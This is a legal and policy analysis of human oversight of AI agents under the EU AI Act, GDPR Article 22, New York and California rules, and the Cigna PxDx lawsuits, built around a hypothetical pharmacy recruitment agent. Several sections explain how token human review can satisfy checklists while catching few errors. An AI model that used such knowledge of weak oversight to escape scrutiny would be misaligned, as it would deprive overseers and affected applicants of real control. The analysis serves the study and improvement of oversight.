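### What the provider has to build

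The first of Article 14's five paragraphs requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, version of 27 July 2026). The Act does not define "effectively" or set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

Under the second paragraph, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. With the recruitment agent, the main risk is discrimination. A recruiter with 3,000 applications will foreseeably approve some rejections without reading them, so the provider arguably has to design the approval screen with that in mind.

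Under the third paragraph, oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

The fourth paragraph lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice malfunctions and unexpected behaviour.
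2. Remain aware of automation bias.
3. Interpret the system's output correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The second ability is the weakest, because knowing about automation bias does not prevent it. A provider might argue that a warning in the manual is enough. The last two abilities let the overseer change the outcome, but they are harder to provide for an agent than for a system that only makes recommendations. A recruiter can ignore a bad score, but once an agent has sent a rejection email, the recruiter cannot unsend it. If the recruiter stops the agent after 1,500 applications, some applicants will already have been rejected and others will have heard nothing. To halt safely, the agent might need to hold its emails for a day and keep a list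 of the applications it has finished.

Only the fifth paragraph of Article 14 requires people to confirm outputs one by one. It covers remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, for example by comparing their faces with a database. Unlocking a phone with your face does not count. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify an identification before the deployer acts on it. If a stadium lawfully used cameras to spot banned fans, two employees would each have to confirm a match before anyone turned the visitor away. They would have to confirm only the visitor's identity, not approve the decision to turn the visitor away.

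EU or national lawmakers can lift the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, so the rule may not apply where a wrong match could do the most harm.

### When a person must approve the action

For all other high-risk systems, Article 14 requires that a person be able to intervene (a switch, in Baum and Laux's terms), but it does not generally require a person to approve each action (a gate).

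A person can oversee a system without looking at individual decisions. *Human oversight of AI systems*, from the Polish legal publication In Principle, gives the example of a system that decides on employees' pay rises. The overseer only checks that the overall results stay within a defined level of parity.

Version B of the recruitment agent could therefore comply with Article 14. The recruiters would need to see what the agent was doing, be able to reopen a rejected application before the jobs were gone, and be able to stop the agent. But approval can still be compulsory:

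- The provider's instructions may require it. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, so if these call for a recruiter to confirm every rejection, version B breaks Article 26.
- Nothing else may work. If an action does serious harm at once and nobody can undo it, a person who can only step in afterwards hardly prevents or minimises the risk.
- Another rule may require a human decision. Under Article 26, police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of a system that identifies people from recordings. Data protection law also restricts solely automated decisions (those made without meaningful human involvement), which could easily include automatic rejections of job applicants.

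The first of these gives the provider a lot of influence. A cautious provider can write an approval step into the manual at no cost to itself, while the pharmacy has to pay the recruiter for the time this takes. Reviewing 3,000 applications takes almost 17 hours at 20 seconds each, or 500 hours at ten minutes each.

### What the deployer has to do

The pharmacy's central duty, on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, is to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A temp who needs a manager's permission to overturn a rejection probably lacks the authority. The pharmacy must also:

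- monitor how the agent operates, and suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that the agent presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights
- report serious incidents immediately
- keep the agent's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them
- ensure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative
- tell applicants that it is using the system to make decisions about them, or to help make them.

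These duties create something close to accountability in Bovens's sense, because the pharmacy must explain itself to an authority that can question and punish it. They also apply in full to version B, so a pharmacy that drops approval still needs someone who watches the agent and can stop it.

Article 26 requires the pharmacy to monitor the agent, but does not expressly require it to measure which of the agent's errors its recruiters catch. It leaves the pharmacy free to organise its own staff and does not specify how much time they must have for each review. Allowing them twenty seconds per application might breach the duty to give overseers the "necessary support", but a regulator would have to argue for that reading.

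A contributor to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, helps deployers prepare for the Act and repeatedly finds gaps in their evidence of how they use, monitor and log their AI systems. One reason is that the deployers think this is the vendor's job.

### Which agents are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways under Article 6. The first is to be a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, or a safety component of such a product, when an outside body must assess the product's safety. The second is to have a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list of uses is exhaustive, and most uses of AI within these areas are not on it.

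Recruitment is on the Annex III list, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example. Answering a pharmacy's customers, managing its orders and releasing its parcels are not on the list, so Articles 14 and 26 probably do not apply to the pharmacy's first agent, with or without the clerk. Mail-order medicine is left out even though the wrong medicine can kill someone, unlike a wrongly rejected job application, because Annex III classifies systems by what people use them for and does not include that use.

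Small changes to the first agent could make it high-risk:

- It takes phone calls and listens for anger. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), by a law firm, mentions a system that analyses customers' voices to decide when to pass them to a human. That is emotion recognition, which is in Annex III. Inferring anger from the wording of an email is not, because the wording is not biometric data.
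- It scores customers' creditworthiness to decide who may pay in instalments.
- It recommends a dose for a particular patient. Software that does this can be a medical device, which would bring in Annex I.

Under Article 2, the Act does not impose deployer duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A parent could therefore let an agent choose a babysitter without assigning anyone to oversee it.

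### What the draft guidelines say about reviewers

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, contain the most detailed reading of these categories. Under the draft, classification depends on the provider's intended purpose for the system. Adding a human reviewer does not change that purpose, so it cannot by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. The provider must ensure human oversight because the system is high-risk.

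The provider of a system on the Annex III list can still claim an exemption under Article 6(3), if the system does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from those patterns, and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review
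- prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people by automatically evaluating personal aspects such as their reliability or performance at work. The provider decides whether a system qualifies, but must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. If an authority finds that a provider misclassified a system to avoid its duties, it can fine the provider.

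The draft works through many recruitment tools, including these:

| Tool | Classification |
|---|---|
| Ranks applicants for recruiters who can override the ranking | High-risk |
| Searches job boards and social media and shortlists candidates | High-risk |
| Checks applicants' backgrounds and gives them risk scores | High-risk |
| Only schedules interviews | Exempt |
| Only confirms that a professional registration is genuine | Exempt |
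| Looks for bias in anonymised past hiring decisions | Exempt |
| Helps applicants improve their own CVs | Not on the list |

Human review is formally part of the background check, but it is close to nominal because employers may drop applicants with a bad score before a caseworker opens the file. The European Commission likewise treats a system for managing existing employees as making decisions if a manager relies significantly on its output, even if the manager formally makes them.

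Under the draft, a provider would struggle to argue that its system has little influence because recruiters read every application in full. A system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation does more than preparatory work. This seems right, because otherwise a provider could escape its duties by promising a review that only its customers can carry out. Human involvement can still support an exemption if it shows that the system's own task is small, as when a person has already finished the assessment and the system only tidies up the wording.

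When an agent links several components that together serve a high-risk purpose, the draft counts them as one high-risk system. A tool that only schedules interviews is exempt, but an agent that ranks applicants and then schedules interviews with the best ones is high-risk as a whole. A component can stay outside the high-risk system only if it is genuinely separable and its output does not materially influence the decision. One passage could mean that no component of an agentic system qualifies for the exemption, though this would conflict with the exception for separable components.

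General-purpose agents may be the hardest to classify. If a provider advertises an agent for almost any office task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the agent's purpose, especially if they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the agent screening CVs. Read strictly, this would make many office agents high-risk, because most of them can sort CVs. A deployer can also make an agent high-risk by changing its purpose. If the provider sold the pharmacy's first agent only for customer service and the pharmacy sets it to rank job applicants, the pharmacy takes on the provider's duties.

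The Commission's guidelines will not be binding even when they are final, because only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, expects authorities to use them as a starting point anyway, so a firm that disagrees with them should keep a written record of its reasons. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year but had apparently not done so by early December.

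### The timetable and the fines

None of the duties in Articles 14 and 26 apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July, just in time to delay them. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, such as the recruitment agent
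- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of Annex I.

The delay came partly because the technical standards that firms would need were not ready. Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU only gained time and that the other changes are mostly cosmetic.

Under Article 111, a system already on the market when the rules start to apply must comply only if its design later changes significantly. A provider that launches a recruitment agent in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years, unless an update counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

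Once the duties apply, a company that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Standard Intelligence, a compliance vendor. The limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones, so a pharmacy with a turnover of 10 million euros would risk at most 300,000 euros. Providers face the same limits for breaching Article 14.

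A rejected applicant receives none of that money. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) points out that the Act does not directly regulate liability. It is built like a product safety law, in which firms have duties and public authorities enforce them. The Commission left compensation to other laws, including the proposed AI Liability Directive, which it later withdrew.

The applicant can complain to the authority under Article 85, and can ask the pharmacy under Article 86 to explain the agent's role in the decision. To get compensation, the applicant must rely on another law, most obviously national law against discrimination in hiring. Product liability law does not cover the loss of a job opportunity.

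A breach of the Act may still be useful in court. In Germany, for example, someone who breaks a law meant to protect particular people can owe them damages, and lawyers can argue that Articles 14 and 26 are such laws. The IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* predicts that if a system causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the provider's instructions. That could help the injured person, but also the provider, which can point to an instruction the overseer ignored.

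### Whether the duties give overseers real power

Melanie Fink, a scholar of European law, wrote a chapter on Article 14 for a commentary published in May 2026. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop*, she judges whether oversight is effective by three markers:

- the overseer's authority
- how well the overseer comprehends the system
- the environment in which the overseer works.

Fink warns that civil servants can be formally accountable for decisions made with AI while lacking the understanding or time to influence them, which she describes as setting the human up for failure. Corrêa and colleagues note that human oversight makes it easier to hold overseers liable, which they connect with fairness because an AI system cannot be liable itself. This combination is worrying for the recruiter in version A, who could be held responsible for 3,000 decisions after looking at each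 for 20 seconds.

The EU AI Act's duties and fines apply to the provider and the deployer, so an employee who oversees a system badly breaks none of its rules. But the deployer has to name its overseers, and their names will be on file when an employer, a court or a professional body looks for someone to blame.

The opposing view is that the duties are meaningful because they require overseers to have real power. On this view, if an overseer cannot override the agent or does not understand what it can do, that is evidence of a breach by the provider or the deployer. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that overseers are effective if they have enough control over the system and its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, enough self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The first three conditions are together sufficient for moral responsibility. If a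 firm ensured that its overseer met them, it would be much fairer to blame the overseer for a mistake.

The Act's text supports this view most strongly on authority, which both articles require. Support is also fairly strong on comprehension, which covers three of the five abilities and the deployer's duty to provide training. Support is weakest on environment. For example, a recruiter may have the legal power to overturn a rejection but no time to find out which rejections are wrong. Corrêa and colleagues similarly criticise the Act for lacking provisions on organisation-level oversight.

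Fink also doubts that checking outputs is the best job for a human. She distinguishes roles concerned with the output, the process and accountability. She thinks people are not very good at double-checking an algorithm's accuracy but are better at listening to the person affected. A recruiter who took calls from rejected applicants might do more good than one who approved every rejection, although this would only help applicants who called.

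### How a regulator could tell

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares checklists with empirical tests. Checklists are simple but may pass oversight that doesn't work, while empirical tests take more effort and depend on the context. Version A would do well on a checklist because the pharmacy has a named recruiter, a training certificate, a stop button and a recorded approval for every rejection.

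*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a forum hosted by the Commission, calls for better evidence. It asks whether a hospital could show, six months after a clinician overrode an AI recommendation, what was on the clinician's screen, which version of the model made the recommendation and whether the clinician could have intervened. The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, so the hospital may have deleted them by then. Remote biometric identification is the only use for which the Act expressly requires logs to identify the people who verified the results.

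A regulator that wanted to test the recruitment agent could use Fink's three markers:

- For authority, it could check how often recruiters overturned the agent and whether anyone reversed or punished them for it.
- For comprehension, it could ask recruiters to explain a sample of scores and say when the agent is likely to be wrong.
- For environment, it could compare the time that recruiters spent on each application with the time needed to read one.

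A low rate of overturned rejections is ambiguous, so the regulator could also plant wrongly rejected applications to see whether recruiters catch them. The test has to be large enough, because if recruiters catch 14 out of 20 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. Recruiters who know about the test will also read more carefully, so the regulator would do better to compare the result with the time they spend reviewing applications on an ordinary day.

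Technical standards could eventually define "effectively" more precisely. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023, and that the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have published one, on providers' quality management, and are still developing the rest, including a draft that covers human oversight, logging and transparency (prEN 18229-1). The International Organization for Standardization is developing separate guidance on human oversight of AI (ISO/IEC 42105).

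The European standard will matter more, because if a high-risk system meets an official harmonised standard, the Act presumes that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. If the standard requires evidence of what overseers catch, providers will have to produce it. If it requires only documents, a provider could get the presumption for a system whose overseers catch almost nothing. The presumption covers the system's design under Article 14, so the pharmacy would still have to show under Article 26 that its recruiters had the competence, authority and support to oversee the system.

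## Laws whose duties depend on whether a human decided

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the pharmacy's recruitment agent is high-risk whether or not a recruiter approves its rejections. Several other laws impose duties only if no human took a meaningful part in the decision. A firm can therefore avoid those duties, and liability for breaching them, by adding a reviewer, even one who changes nothing.

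### Adding a person to avoid a rule

When a firm keeps a human involved to avoid more burdensome rules, Crootof and colleagues call it regulatory arbitrage. One of their examples is American medical software. Diagnostic software can need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration, which takes time and money. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that only advises health professionals, if those professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Duke University's Sepsis Watch warns hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developers worked closely with regulatory officials to make sure it qualified for the exemption.

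This exemption makes sense if doctors do some of the checking that the regulator would otherwise do. But Crootof and colleagues point out that the exemption depends on what the developer intends. The software does not have to stop working when a doctor follows its advice without looking at the basis for it.

Human involvement can also protect a decision from challenge in court. Successful American lawsuits over governments' use of algorithms have mostly attacked the procedure, not the result. A teachers' union in Houston, for instance, sued over an algorithm used to evaluate and dismiss teachers, arguing that it denied them due process. Such claims become weaker if the government can say that an official made the decision.

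### "Solely automated" decisions in EU law

The best-known rule of this kind is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. It restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. A firm may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person contest the decision and have a human review it. The firm must also explain the logic involved.

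Regulators can fine a firm up to 20 million euros or 4% of its worldwide turnover for breaching Article 22 of the GDPR. Unlike the AI Act, the GDPR also lets people claim compensation, including for distress, so a rejected applicant has more to gain from Article 22 than from the AI Act's oversight rules.

Article 22 applies to the recruitment agent in version B. The pharmacy could argue that it needs automatic rejections to hire anyone. In guidelines adopted in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities accepted this argument for an employer with tens of thousands of applications, but the pharmacy has only 3,000.

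At 30 euros an hour, the 20-second approvals in version A cost about 500 euros for all 3,000 applications, while spending ten minutes on each would cost 15,000 euros. If the quick approvals count as human involvement, the pharmacy can avoid Article 22 for about 500 euros.

Lawyers disagreed early on about whether nominal human involvement counts. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that, because of the word "solely", it might be enough to take a decision outside Article 22. The 2018 guidelines reject that reading and, as Crootof and colleagues explain, require meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. A decision is still solely automated if a person routinely applies the system's output without influencing the result. On this view, the pharmacy would not escape Article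 22 by spending the 500 euros. The guidelines do not bind judges, however, so court rulings also matter.

### The courts on credit scores and drivers

The EU Court of Justice gave its main ruling on Article 22 in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023). SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The company would explain its method only in general terms, and said that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

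The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led a bank to refuse a loan. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, customers might get no explanation of the score, because the bank could not give one and SCHUFA would not have to. The judges also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

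After *SCHUFA*, it is harder for a company to avoid Article 22 by putting a human at the end of an automated process. Suppose a software company scores the pharmacy's applicants, and recruiters almost always reject those with low scores. The software company may then be making automated decisions itself, even though a recruiter signs every rejection. But the court did not define when a recruiter "draws strongly" on a score. One who follows the score 99% of the time presumably does, while one who follows it 60% of the time may not.

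The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt more directly with reviewers in April 2023, in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers it accused of fraud, and said that a specialist team had reviewed the evidence. A lower court had accepted this as human involvement in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown the team's part to be much more than a "purely symbolic act". The drivers were therefore entitled to information about how Uber had reached the decisions. The court also treated Ola's automated fraud scores for drivers as falling under Article 22.

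The Uber ruling is about as close as the case law comes to version A. Uber lost because it failed to prove that its review was meaningful. Under the GDPR, a firm must be able to demonstrate that it complies, so the drivers did not have to show what Uber's employees had looked at. The pharmacy would also have trouble proving that its review was meaningful, because 3,000 approvals at 20 seconds each are poor evidence that anybody weighed the applications.

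### Reforms in the UK and the EU

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, firms may make most significant decisions automatically if they inform the person and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

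The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". When a firm judges whether involvement is meaningful, it must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can specify further what counts. The reform lets firms automate more, but it also puts into statute a test that had existed only in guidelines. A British pharmacy has less reason than a German one to hire a token reviewer, since it may lawfully run version B, but it might still want one to avoid the safeguards.

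In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the present rule as a general ban on solely automated decisions and says the Commission wants to abandon it. The proposal would also let a firm rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision, which would help the pharmacy defend version B.

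Member states resisted the changes to Article 22's structure. An early compromise draft in the Council dropped them, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that welcomed the move. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the Council had agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. Negotiations with the other EU institutions come next, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. The existing Article 22 applies until the institutions agree on a text.

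### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job candidates. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software in advance.

These duties apply only if the tool substantially assists or replaces "discretionary decision making". Under the city's rules, this means that the employer does one of the following:

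- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a human's judgement.

An employer can avoid this definition fairly easily. A New York pharmacy could, for example, give the agent's score a weight of 49% and the recruiter's overall impression 51%. The score would not outweigh every other criterion, so the pharmacy could argue that it needs no audit. But if the recruiter forms that impression in 20 seconds with the score on the screen, the weights are a poor measure of how much the score affects the decision.

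The employer makes this judgement itself. It doesn't have to register its tools or tell the city why it thinks they are exempt.

To test what an outsider could learn about compliance, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents that the law requires (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found bias audits from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

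It would be a mistake to conclude that the other 95% were evading the law. An employer without a published audit may:

- not use such a tool at all, or have stopped using one
- use one, but let recruiters make the decisions in a way that really does put it outside the law
- have written its recruiters into the process only to avoid the audit
- have notified candidates by email, which the law allows and the students could not see
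- be breaking the law, knowingly or not.

Only the third explanation is regulatory arbitrage, and nobody outside the company can distinguish it from the others, which is why Wright and colleagues chose the term "null compliance". The study is good evidence that the law produced little public information, but it cannot show how many employers used a human reviewer to avoid the law.

In December 2025, an audit by the New York State Comptroller found weak enforcement. The responsible city agency had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. When the auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints, staff misrouted 75% of the calls. Given the gap between the two reviews, an employer that misjudges its own position,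 honestly or not, runs little risk.

### California's definition of human involvement

California has a stricter test. From 1 January 2027, businesses covered by its privacy law must tell people before using automated technology to make significant decisions about them, such as decisions on jobs, loans, housing or healthcare. They must also explain the decision on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. These duties apply if the technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means the business uses the output to decide without human involvement.

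The California Privacy Protection Agency, which wrote the rules, counts a person as involved only if that person:

1. knows how to interpret and use the technology's output
2. reviews and analyses the output and any other information relevant to the decision
3. has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The recruiter in version A probably fails the second condition, because 20 seconds is too short to analyse a job application. But the agency narrowed its rules before adopting them. An earlier draft covered technology that substantially facilitated a human's decision, for instance by supplying a key factor. The final version lets a business avoid the duties if its reviewers meet the three conditions, even when the technology's output strongly influences them.

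Separate California rules on employment discrimination are much harder to avoid. In force since October 2025, they cover any computer process that makes an employment decision or "facilitates human decision making" about one, so they still apply if an employer adds a recruiter to the process.

### When the law requires a human

Some laws require a human decision-maker. Crootof and colleagues note that only certain professionals may write prescriptions, so a drug recommended by software still needs a prescription from one of them. In Colorado, when a government decision based on facial recognition has legal effects, trained people with the authority to change it must give it "meaningful human review."

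Here a firm keeps a human involved to comply with a rule rather than to avoid one, but it can still save money by having that person do as little as possible. The best-documented accusation that a firm did this concerns Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers.

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors were rejecting claims in batches without opening patients' files. Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which checks each test or treatment against a list of the illnesses Cigna will pay to have it used for. The system is more than ten years old and far simpler than an AI agent, but the doctor's position resembles the clerk's in version A.

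Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied about 121,000 claims in those two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

We can't tell from these speeds how many denials were wrong. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the system's development, said that it only identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. If so, a careful doctor would have denied the same claims more slowly. At least one denial was overturned. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. The patient got the money only after he went to an outside reviewer, who judged the test medically necessary.

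Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that these reviews take place after treatment and so do not deny anyone care.

### The lawsuits against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) repeats the figure of 1.2 seconds and cites ProPublica's article for it, so the complaint is not a second source for the number. The patients argued that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director, and that California law allows only a licensed health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary.

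Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that doctors did make the decisions because they used the system to deny the claims. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He wrote that Cigna's reading of its plans, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", conflicted with the plans' plain language. On the California statute, he added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm.

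As in *Mobley*, the judge assumed the allegations were true without deciding whether they were. The ruling means only that a doctor's click would not be enough if the doctors behaved as the patients allege.

Cigna also argued that federal law on employee benefits overrides the California statute. Drozd disagreed, because the statute regulates insurance by limiting what insurers and customers can agree on. Californians can no longer accept decisions by "anyone or anything" other than a licensed professional in exchange for a lower premium. An insurer that wants to save money on medical review therefore has a reason to keep the doctor and shorten the review.

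Cigna won several points:

- The judge dismissed every claim for unpaid benefits, because the patients had not identified the terms of their plans that entitled them to payment. They chose not to amend the complaint.
- Three of the six patients could not challenge the use of PxDx. Cigna submitted a sworn statement that their claims had never gone through it, and they had no evidence to the contrary.
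- One patient, Randall Rentsch, sued too late under California law. His 2018 denial letter had mentioned the system, though he said he only understood its role after reading the article.

In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that it broke the law and that PxDx is an "algorithm". The *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) gives Cigna's account in more detail. Cigna says medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial. It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors overturn denials on appeal if patients supply evidence that the treatment was necessary.

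A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) removed another patient from the case in August 2026, leaving Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh. By then, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed a 29 October deadline for the patients to request permission to represent a larger group, and the trial date is 30 November 2027. In a similar case in Connecticut, Cigna sought dismissal in March 2024, according to Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023). The 2025 order remains the main ruling on whether the doctors' sign-off was enough, and the length and quality of their reviews are still in dispute.

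### What Cigna's reviewers were for

Internal documents help explain why Cigna used the system. Individual review could cost a few hundred dollars per denial, so paying cheap claims had been less expensive than reviewing them. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, and to save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. According to ProPublica, the company estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, patients would appeal about 890 of the 17,800 denials, and Cigna would keep most of the savings even if every appeal succeeded.

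This is evidence of a motive for denying claims in bulk. It does not show that Cigna employed doctors to protect itself from lawsuits, since state laws already required it to use them. A former official who helped conceive the system said that colleagues thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", and that the company's lawyers then approved it. That suggests Cigna knew of the legal risk and thought about how little review would satisfy the law. But the official spoke anonymously, and a careful company would also ask its lawyers about a legal risk.

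The doctors received monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. A company that relied on its doctors to catch errors would also want to know how many wrong denials they stopped, but the reporting mentions no such measure. The documents Cigna has given the patients may show whether it tracked this.

The doctors' signatures did not get the case dismissed, but they may have protected Cigna for years. Few patients will go to court over a few hundred dollars, and a letter signed by a doctor gives them little reason to suspect that nobody read their file. The system had been running for more than a decade before the 2023 article.

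### Whether tests of "meaningful" involvement work

The table applies three of the tests to recruiters who check an agent's proposed rejections. "Yes" means the law's extra duties apply despite the recruiter's check.

| What the recruiter does | GDPR, under the 2018 guidelines | New York City | California privacy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each rejection in 20 seconds without opening the application | Yes | Yes | Yes |
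| Reads each application but cannot overturn the agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reads each application, can overturn the agent and nearly always agrees with it | Probably not | Depends on the weight given to the score | Probably not |

As written, all three laws deal properly with the 20-second recruiter, but that recruiter is hard to tell apart from the careful one in the last row. Both approve nearly everything, and a rejected applicant gets the same email from either. The three patients who could not challenge PxDx had a similar problem, because only Cigna's records showed how it had handled their claims.

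The burden of proof therefore matters a great deal. Uber had to show that its review was meaningful, and it failed. New York City has to discover for itself that an employer has wrongly claimed to be exempt, and it has rarely checked. Requiring firms to record how long each review took and what the reviewer opened would make token review easier to detect, although a firm could respond by keeping files open for longer.

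Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, look instead at how the process is built and ask whether the human's answers can change the output. In what they call trivial monitoring, the human can only let the machine continue or stop it. In endpoint action, the machine hands over to the human for the final step, such as choosing between several options. In involved interaction, the human and the machine pass the work back and forth, and each answer shapes what the machine does next.

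A recruiter who can only accept or block a ready-made rejection is doing trivial monitoring. This has some value if blocking the email puts the applicant back in the running, but little if the application then sits in a queue until the jobs are gone. Chiodo and colleagues also warn that a firm could ask a person a series of pointless questions to make the review look meaningful. The pharmacy could, for example, make its recruiters tick ten boxes before every rejection, even if none of the answers affected the result.

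A firm can meet these tests honestly and still fail to protect applicants from the agent's mistakes, because none of the laws in the table requires it to show that its reviewers catch errors. A recruiter can understand the scores, read every application and have full authority to overturn the agent, yet still agree with its mistakes because of automation bias. That review would meet California's three conditions, so the duties would no longer apply.

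## How well human reviewers catch errors

If a pharmacy stops having clerks approve each of an agent's actions, it loses the protection of the errors they were catching. Suppose the agent proposes 100 harmful actions a month. If the clerks stop 60 of them, 40 get through with approval and 100 without it. If the clerks stop only 5, 95 get through even with approval, so dropping it adds little danger. Evidence on how many errors reviewers catch comes from experiments and from records of how people use agents.

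### Automation bias before agents

Psychologists documented automation bias in aviation long before AI agents existed, and often describe it as a lapse of attention. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) stresses that technical, psychological and social causes interact. A clerk may be tired, trust an agent that has been right all week, and have a manager who dislikes delays. A warning on the screen does not address any of these causes. The bias is also hard to prove in a particular case, because for many decisions nobody knows the right answer. Anyone can check a tablet's strength against a prescription, but whether a recruiter should have rejected an applicant is a matter of opinion.

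*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms next to suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A real product with that many errors would soon lose its users' trust, so the size of the effect may not carry over to hospitals.

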